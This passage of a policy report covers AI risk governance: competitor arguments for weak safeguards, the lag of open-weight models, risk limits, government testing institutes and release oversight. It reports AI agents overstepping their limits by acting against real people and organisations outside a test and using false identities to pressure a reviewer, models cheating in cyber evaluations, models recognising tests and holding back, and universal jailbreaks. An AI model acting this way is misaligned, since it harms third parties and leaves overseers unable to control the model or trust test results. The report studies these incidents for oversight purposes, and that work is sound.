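The invented example shows what happens if the first two conditions hold only in part. As before, groups with an unrestricted AI model succeed 8% of the time and the others 5%. Suppose 60 of the 100 groups use the rival's model, while the other 40 have never heard of it or can't get it to work. The yearly loss is then $34m. If a better-known company with an equally capable model drops its safeguards because "attackers already have this", the other 40 groups get an unrestricted model too, and the loss rises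 to $40m. The company was right about 60 of the groups, but its decision still added $6m a year.

Combining models could increase the risk further. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code, so an attacker with both could do more than with either alone. In that case, even the 60 groups that already had the rival's model would benefit from access to a second model.

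The argument is even weaker for harms that don't involve an attacker. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people get hurt when a second company's chatbot does the same, because more people are exposed. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human oversight. A second such model would roughly double the chance that at least one escapes, assuming the two risks are independent.

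### A tester with no model to sell

An institute could establish some of these facts better than a competitor could. It can give every model the same tasks, tools and budget, so that differences in the scores mostly reflect the models. Developers may also be more willing to describe confidential safeguards to a government body than to a rival. Unlike a competitor, an institute would not gain customers by concluding that a company's safeguards are weak.

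The institutes already do some of this. In July, the British and American institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared the Chinese model with others on ExploitBench, a test of known browser flaws. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on the same test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the British institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. Rival developers would be unlikely to get that kind of access.

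An institute would still need developers' cooperation to assess models that aren't public, and a developer with something to hide could refuse. The institute might also favour companies from its own country. Tests can't show how many criminals know about a model or would switch to it, so the institute would need help from the police and intelligence agencies.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

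The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is a good example of a measurement across developers. It reported how long open-weight models took to reach the abilities of the best closed ones. An open-weight model is the clearest case of a less protected competitor, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw the model.

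The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones that a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally require ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these tests, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

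On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. These results give a lag of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

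The result for the simulated networks is weaker evidence, because there were only a few networks and none had active defenders. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate at the upper end of the same range.

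In December, the institute found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model whose weights became public in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. This matters because closed models had made some of their largest gains in the spring, and in July the institute could not predict whether open-weight models would follow.

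The lag between a closed model's release and the point when attackers get an equally able model without safeguards gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a developer uses its new closed model to find a security flaw and tells everyone on the day of release, and half of the organisations still exposed fix the flaw every 60 days. With a lag of ten months, about 3% of organisations would still be exposed when attackers get their model, compared with 25% if the lag were four months.

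The comparison also shows when a competitor clause could apply. A company can't use open-weight models to justify weak cyber safeguards on its newest model, because no open-weight model matches it for several months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. The existence of open-weight models is a much better justification for weak safeguards on a year-old model.

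The conditions about attackers still matter, even for old models. Price is unlikely to keep many attackers from switching to an open-weight model. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices, while the comparable closed model cost $12.50. DeepSeek's safeguards also did little, since it only occasionally refused a task and the institute got past refusals by asking again. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A well-funded gang could probably manage this, but an amateur might stay with a familiar chatbot.

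The lag measures ability rather than total risk. An institute could also publish a yearly estimate of the combined harm from all available models, relative to a fixed baseline such as 2023. It would have to combine its own tests with estimates of attackers and defences, so the range would be wide, but a series of these estimates could reveal a steady rise that would not appear in any single developer's report. The estimates should also count the help that AI gives defenders, which might offset some of the harm.

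### Who has set limits on total risk

An estimate of total risk can only inform a decision if someone has decided how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to do the same before the next summit in France, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. That summit took place in February 2025, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues were still citing a United Nations panel's argument that shared thresholds were urgently needed.

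The companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, while public authorities in older industries have put numbers on the likelihood of harm:

| Who set it | What it covers | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear regulator | Severe damage to a reactor's core | Less than about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US aviation regulator | Each type of failure that would prevent a safe landing | Less than about 1 in a billion per flight hour |
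| Anthropic | A model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | No number |
| OpenAI | A model that gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | No number |

The nuclear figure comes from a goal that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986 for people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, or roughly one in two million a year. The limit on core damage is a more practical benchmark for engineers. The Commission uses these figures as goals to guide its decisions, and doesn't require each plant to prove that it meets them exactly.

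Aviation regulators also started from the total risk. They observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to faults in the aircraft's systems. They required new designs to do no worse, so system faults could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each failure once per billion flight hours.

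Nuclear regulators also deal with small increases in risk that add up. Under the Commission's guidance, an operator can usually make a change to a plant that raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must also show that the plant's total chance is below about one in 10,000. The Commission would not normally consider a larger increase. The guidance also calls for operators to track the combined effect of successive changes. A similar rule for AI would stop a series of 5% increases once the total reached the limit.

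However, limiting the risk at each plant doesn't fully control the national total. The United States has about 95 reactors. If each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country could expect about one such accident a century, or about two if it had twice as many reactors.

Dividing up a limit would be harder for AI. Ten developers could each get a tenth of the allowance for medical advice that harms users, since that kind of harm grows with the number of users. But a bioterrorist needs only one sufficiently capable model. If nine developers have excellent safeguards and the tenth has none, the total risk may be nearly as high as if all ten had none. A limit on misuse would therefore have to require good safeguards from every developer whose model is capable enough, including those that publish their weights. In a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese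 company behind GLM, Tse and colleagues accept that open-weight releases need a wider margin of safety because the developer can't add protections later.

### Should governments set a number for AI?

A government has the authority to make this choice for people who never agreed to a company's terms of service. It can also apply one limit to every developer in its country, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Anthropic itself argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. A public number also gives critics something definite to dispute. People can argue about whether 100 extra ransomware attacks a year would be too many, but few can say whether a model makes an attack "significantly" more likely.

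The main objection is that nobody could tell whether a developer had met the limit. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but for AI-assisted ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates ranged from $9m to $1.7bn a year. A limit of $200m would fall well inside that range. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range and no clear line. A company could then choose assumptions that put its model under the limit, and an official could choose others to block a model for political reasons.

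A government could also set the limit too strictly, which could delay medical research and deprive defenders of tools they need, or too loosely, which could make a dangerous release look officially approved. And one country's limit would not stop criminals there from downloading a model that a foreign company had published.

These objections are stronger against a precise pass mark than against governments deciding how much harm is acceptable. Companies already make that decision when they set their thresholds, with the same poor data and less authority. A government could follow the nuclear example and set a numerical goal for total risk, then turn it into requirements that assessors can check, such as which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds and recommend including a margin of safety for errors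 in the estimates.

The approach would probably work better for cybercrime than for biological weapons. Each year, officials could compare reported ransomware losses with the goal and tighten the requirements if losses rose too far, though they would have to judge how much of the rise was due to AI. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence that a limit was too loose could be a catastrophe. A government could still set a goal for them but would have to rely much more on the margin of safety.

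### Should an institute do more than advise?

If a government did set a limit, an institute that can only advise might find that a model breaks it but would be unable to stop the developer from releasing the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

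Making the tests mandatory would not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI would not be able to block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI could keep up with every release, which is a concern given its $10m budget.

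There are good reasons not to give the institutes themselves the power to block releases. The British and American institutes rely on voluntary access, and developers might share less with a body that could use the information to stop a product. An institute that both measured the risk and decided whether it was acceptable would also be judging its own work, which is one of the objections to leaving everything to developers. It might be tempted to present uncertain results as clear to justify a decision it had already made.

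American transport policy separates these roles. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and can ground aircraft. The Board can criticise the FAA as well as manufacturers, and the FAA has to answer the Board's recommendations but can reject them. Similarly, an AI institute could publish its estimate of the total risk and state whether that risk exceeds the limit, while a separate regulator, empowered by the legislature, decided what developers had to do. Two bodies would act more slowly than one, so the regulator would probably need a way to pause a release briefly while the institute finished its tests.

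## Independent government tests of the same models

An institute needs some evidence of its own if regulators are to take its advice seriously. The British and American institutes currently get much of theirs by testing models that the developers have already tested. Taxpayers could reasonably question this repeat testing, because the developer has more staff, more computing power and better access to the model, and may have spent months on the same question.

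### Why test a model twice

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives several reasons for governments to run their own tests. A tester with no commercial interest can verify what a company claims about its model, and may find weaknesses in the safeguards that the company missed. A government tester can also use secret knowledge about weapons or hackers to design its tests. Repeating the same tests on each new model shows officials which abilities are coming, so that they can prepare. Company reports are less useful for this because each company chooses its own tests.

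A second capability test is also worthwhile because the first may underestimate the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows a model can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence of the model's limits, which is why OpenAI called its own biology results a lower bound. In one experiment, the British institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A developer short of time could have reported the lower rate in good faith.

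A second tester adds more when the two testers make different mistakes. Suppose a developer and an institute would each miss a certain dangerous ability 20% of the time (an invented figure). If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the misses have a common cause, such as a model that recognises tests and holds back, both could miss it nearly 20% of the time, and the second test would add almost nothing. One reason to worry about this is that in April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name despite some initial countermeasures.

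The institute's fastest tests are automated sets of questions and tasks, which software scores. Some give the model tools and a long task to complete on its own, such as breaking into a practice network. In expert red teaming, which is slower, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Uplift studies are slower still because they need human volunteers.

Testers often have little time before a release, so in 2024 the institute was piloting a system in which worrying results from quick automated tests would trigger slower ones. The quick tests take a few days, a standard investigation takes one to two weeks, and a full one takes several weeks. This saves a lot of work, but if a quick test misses an ability, nobody runs the slower test that would have found it. The institute called the reliability of the quick tests an open scientific question.

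### Who should build which test

An organisation can run a test that another one built. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four arrangements for building tests. An institute can build a test alone, which protects secrets but costs a lot. It can hire specialists and build the test jointly with them. It can pay outsiders to work independently, which encourages new ideas but gives the institute less control over quality. Or it can leave the job to the AI company, which has the most expertise but also an interest in a reassuring result. Outside testers who depend on AI companies for their income can have a similar conflict of interest.

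Thurnherr and colleagues choose between these arrangements by considering the risk and the method. For the risk, they ask what expertise the test's builder needs, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the test is, and who has an incentive to prevent the harm. For the method, they ask how much model access and technical skill the builder needs, what the work costs, and how easily someone else can check that the finished test works.

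Anyone who lacks the necessary skill, clearance, access or money drops out. Among those left, the questions are who would be fastest and who is independent enough, given how serious the risk is. A company with a conflict of interest may still be suitable if a public body could tell that its test was faulty. Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases:

| What the test examines | What decides the matter | Who should build it |
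|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, when testers have almost complete access to it | Classified information, rare skills, extensive access and very severe harm | The institutes and other public bodies |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons with public information, in a study with human participants | Rare skills and very severe harm, but little secrecy and no special access | Outsiders with public funding, and possibly AI companies under a legal duty, if others can check their tests |
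| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, when testers have no more access than ordinary users | Plenty of expertise outside government, mostly unclassified information and no special access | The same as for public biological information |

The first two cases concern the same kind of weapon, but their answers differ because they use different methods. A researcher who asks volunteers to do harmless laboratory work, with and without a model, needs to know biology but probably doesn't need classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating how often this work requires a security clearance.

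Practice doesn't always match these answers. The British institute built Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer to joint development than to an independent grant, but it still fits the criteria because the institute runs Zero Energy on models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. Scale AI and CAISSI also jointly developed DualChem, a chemistry test.

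The criteria can conflict, and they have no weights to settle which takes priority. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If a new kind of attack appeared, a developer might be able to put together a rough test within days, so urgency would be a reason to choose the developer even though the institute has better incentives. Ease of checking probably matters most in such a case, because the institute could let the developer go first and look for faults afterwards.

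Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their framework from a 2024 study by Merlin Stein and colleagues, which compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. By their account, Stein's group found that government bodies or government-appointed private auditors tend to do more of the testing and judging where the risk is high and the information sensitive. But too much government involvement can make the system less efficient. In American aviation, for example, the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work so it doesn't have to hire all those specialists itself. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of those employees.

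Nine cases can show what regulators commonly do, but not that it works best. The pattern still supports a large government role in testing whether models can help with biological weapons or attacks on power stations, because those tests clearly involve high risk and sensitive information. It gives much less support for government tests of whether a chatbot is polite or flatters its users.

### What the tests have found

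The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the broadest set of public results, covering two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates scored 38% in biology, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or roughly 61%. The gap was wider on biology questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, where human experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little above 80%.

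The institute's studies of people are more useful for a risk model. It asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. How much this raises the probability of success depends on how often the internet group succeeded. Hypothetically, if 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, about 34% of the AI group would have done so. If 50% of the internet group did, the figure for the AI group would be about 82%.

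A good plan doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, and OpenAI hypothesised that a lack of practical skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation may not mean that consulting the model more helped, since the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder at the bench.

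The cyber results in the *Trends Report* are already badly out of date. In the report, the best models of 2025 completed half the apprentice-level tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023, and one had just become the first to complete any task that normally requires ten years' experience. On one practice network, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, and the institute described it as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks.

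These earlier practice networks contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy has none, and its design follows many of the defences that security specialists recommend. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a route into such a network by itself. Constantin reports the results for three OpenAI models:

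| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. To get in, the models came up with theories about the network and tested them, and they wrote or fixed software when they needed it. According to the institute, models had not worked this way on its earlier networks.

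GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true success rate above about 78%, and they cover only this one network. The typical gang in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model makes 200 attempts a year. At $168 each, the AI would cost the gang about $34,000 a year, while a single successful attack brings in $165,000 in ransom on average. Cost would therefore be a small obstacle for a gang that could get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. Zero Energy doesn't show what share of real companies have defences this good.

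Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer. The test clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but once models pass a test every time, it can measure further improvement only in speed and cost.

The institute also tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions that work for many harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, though they had become harder to find, at least for biology. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, but needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method for a model released six months later.

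A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break will probably stop most amateurs. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work until the company notices and fixes it. The institute also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into safeguards, so a government that knows only a model's capability scores can't infer how good its safeguards are.

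Government tests have some of the same faults as developers' own. In July 2026, the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that the usual limits on how much computing agents can use affect how capable they appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A low score from a government tester may therefore be as misleading as one from a company.

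### Whether the results changed a developer's decision

Government testing has had its clearest effects on safeguards. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described how the British and American institutes work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses. The companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

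It is much harder to tell whether a government test has ever delayed a release or changed a risk rating:

| Government test | Visible effect on the developer | What outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | The companies fixed weaknesses | How serious the weaknesses were, and how many remain |
| The *Trends Report* of December 2025 | None that anyone could trace | Which company most of the results belong to, since the institute chose not to compare developers |
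| GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, spring 2026 | None evident | Whether the results affected OpenAI's release plans |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, November 2026 | None evident, though the results support OpenAI's own rating | Whether OpenAI would have chosen the same rating without them |

The timing of the Zero Energy tests shows why this is difficult. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards and rated it Critical for cyber, and the institute published its results on 1 December. OpenAI had already given the older GPT-6 Astra the same rating, so it may well have reached this one on its own. Or the institute's early results may have removed some remaining doubt. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to compare what OpenAI planned before the test with what it did afterwards.

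The institute uses findings from the tests in its daily contact with AI companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This is plausible, but the government is describing its own institute's influence. That influence also depends on voluntary access, which looked uncertain in September 2026, as Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

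Zero Energy had a more visible effect on defenders. When the results came out, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This advice did not require OpenAI to change anything, and it is useful even if OpenAI's safeguards work perfectly, because open-weight models have been reaching similar cyber abilities within months.

### Test results and harm in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects society, has criticised this kind of testing, arguing that tests of a model in isolation reveal little about the harm it will cause in use. For instance, a model might answer medical questions very well in a test but still injure patients in a clinic where nobody has time to check its advice. Another might do poorly on a test of persuasion and still do damage because millions of lonely people talk to it every night.

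The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it could not turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, and that factors outside an AI system also affect the risk. It advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and considered the science too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe.

So the criticism makes the two organisations' disagreement about the evidence look larger than it is. The greater danger is that other people will draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. A minister who hears that government experts tested a model before its release may assume that it passed, although the institute doesn't pass or fail models. If the institute spends most of its budget on pre-release tests, the government may also learn too little about how AI affects clinics and lonely people.

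The criticism is a strong reason not to treat a low score as reassurance, but a weaker reason not to treat a high score as a warning. After Zero Energy, nobody needed to count the gangs before advising hospitals to repair their software sooner. The count matters for harder decisions, such as whether to spend another £100 million on hospital security or whether to restrict a model that defenders also use.

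Some of the institute's work does cover AI in use. In 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what tasks people give the agents. That year it also published a method for measuring how much AI models could help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The institute has tried to make its tests more realistic, for instance by giving models the same internet access a human attacker would have. This realism caused an accident in July 2026.

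### An experiment that reached real people

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, published in August. The institute stopped all related tests within about an hour.

The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only practice networks, but in 10 of the runs they took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm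 was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, went wrong in this way. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it is unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

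Some of the causes were the institute's own choices and mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. But other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. The institute also had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it started. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider.

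Independent testing therefore creates risks as well as finding them. Every organisation that runs a capable model without its usual safeguards is another place where an agent could get out of control. If each such organisation had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one serious accident among five of them would be almost 10%. This is an argument for keeping the most dangerous tests in a few very secure places, even though more testers would catch more of each other's mistakes. The institute also planned to have METR review the incident, since it could not credibly be the only judge of its own conduct.

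The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and they make extra checks that an agent can solve each task as intended.

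Tighter controls may make the results less realistic, because a criminal's agent would not face them. For some questions, a simulation can replace the real internet. On 28 September, the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Nobody outside the laboratory was in danger this time, but a model that suspects its targets are fictional may behave differently when they are real.

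## Combining company and independent assessments in one release decision

Before a model is released, its developer may have its own test results, an external assessor's review and an institute's findings, which somebody has to combine into one decision. Banks have a similar problem, because the traders who take a risk often know the most about it but may earn a bonus if it pays off. Many banks therefore have several groups, with different knowledge and different managers, check the same risk.

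### The three lines and the outside assessors

Risk managers call this arrangement the "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could adopt it. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks from day to day. In an AI company, these would be the research leads and product managers, and above them the executive in charge of research or products. The second line is the risk and legal specialists who help the builders and challenge their work. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that doesn't answer to the company's managers. It checks whether everyone else is doing their job and reports to the board. Outside directors need such a team because they work part-time and otherwise rely on executives for information.

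*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar structure for AI developers. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for it. A chief risk officer runs the process and questions the owners' decisions but, to avoid a conflict of interest, doesn't make them. Internal audit reports to the board's audit committee, and external auditors supply technical expertise that internal auditors may lack.

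With external assessors and institutes included, there are five layers:

| Layer | What it can check | What it can't check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that builds and tests the model | Abilities and safeguards, with full access | Its own blind spots | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra |
| A separate risk function | Whether the evidence supports the team's conclusion | Anything the team doesn't show it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
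| Internal audit | Whether procedures and safeguards work as the company describes | Technical questions beyond the auditors' expertise | Microsoft's internal audit |
| An external assessor | Selected tests, and the company's reasoning | Whatever the company withholds, and changes after the review | METR's reviews for Anthropic |
| An institute | Abilities across many developers, with classified knowledge of threats | How the company reaches its decisions, unless the company explains | The British institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |

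Anthropic's failure to run its filters on contractors' conversations is a good example of a problem that an internal audit could catch. No test of the model would have revealed it, but an auditor could have listed every group with access to the models and checked that the filters ran for each one.

The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, only some evidence about internal audit. In one small German survey, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics point out that the risk specialists may see only what the builders choose to show them, and that each group may assume another has done the checking. If the people in all five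 layers read the same summary of the same tests, the layers provide little more protection than a single check.

### What companies have promised

Few developers have committed to such a structure in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Scores on independent oversight varied widely:

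| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| An executive in charge of the risk process | Anthropic, 75% | Nine scored 0% |
| A management committee dedicated to risk | G42, 90% | Ten scored 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | At least seven scored 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50% |
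| A promise not to interfere with outside findings | None | All twelve scored 0% |

Even some of the high scores come with reservations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's policy but also approves release decisions with the chief executive, so the same person helps make and check those decisions. Anthropic's yearly outside audit covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written every report it promised without checking whether any of them was right.

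The study scores what companies promise, and their practice can be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and most members of both groups work at SaferAI, so a low score partly means that a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company with the top score in two rows of the table. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores.

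Anthropic's scores are for a policy it replaced in February 2026. Under the July version, external reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. That would probably earn Anthropic some credit in the last row.

A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of the twelve companies would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis would score only 28%. Nobody yet knows how to estimate some AI risks well, but companies have been appointing auditors and risk committees for decades, so the lack of oversight is mostly a choice.

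### A procedure in five steps

No developer seems to follow all of the procedure below, though parts of it exist. In the invented ransomware case used earlier, each criminal group makes 10 attempts a year, each success costs $0.5m, and groups succeed 5% of the time without the new model. Suppose public authorities have set a limit of $50m on the yearly loss.

In the first step, the institute describes the threat by telling the developer, before it tests its model, that there are between 80 and 150 groups. This comes first because a developer that had already seen its test results could choose a number of groups that kept the loss under the limit. No institute seems to issue ranges like this, and the closest British equivalent is the NCSC's forecasts. Google DeepMind's framework provides for "model independent information", which is evidence about a risk that doesn't come from testing the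 model, but Stelling and colleagues found that most developers track only what their models can do.

**In step 2, the developer tests the model and drafts a risk model.** It finds that groups using the model would succeed 8% of the time, so the yearly loss would be $32m to $60m. OpenAI does the testing part. Its staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on the planned safeguards, and send both to its Safety Advisory Group. But none of the twelve frameworks included probabilities for the steps in a risk model.

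Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. A developer can roughly predict a model's abilities from the computing power it plans to use, and start early on safeguards that take a long time to build.

**Step 3: an external assessor repeats the main tests and reviews the reasoning.** Suppose the assessor gets better performance out of the model and puts the success rate at 10%. The loss would then be between $40m and $75m. External assessors have done both parts of this step, though for different developers. METR (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its work. For Anthropic, METR reviewed the reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6, but the review began after customers had started using the model.

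Reviewing the developer's argument and testing the model independently reveal different mistakes. A reviewer can spot a weak inference but may not notice a danger that the argument doesn't cover. An independent tester is more likely to find such a danger but won't learn how the company reached its conclusion.

**In step 4, the developer decides and records its reasons.** It might add user checks that keep half of the groups from using the model. With the assessor's success rate, the loss would fall to between $30m and about $56m. The top of that range is still over the limit, so the developer has to either explain why it accepts that possibility or delay the release. Anthropic records its reasons in a risk report, which has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its experts draft the report, other staff criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible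 Scaling Officer make the decision. However, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each new model, and GovAI notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

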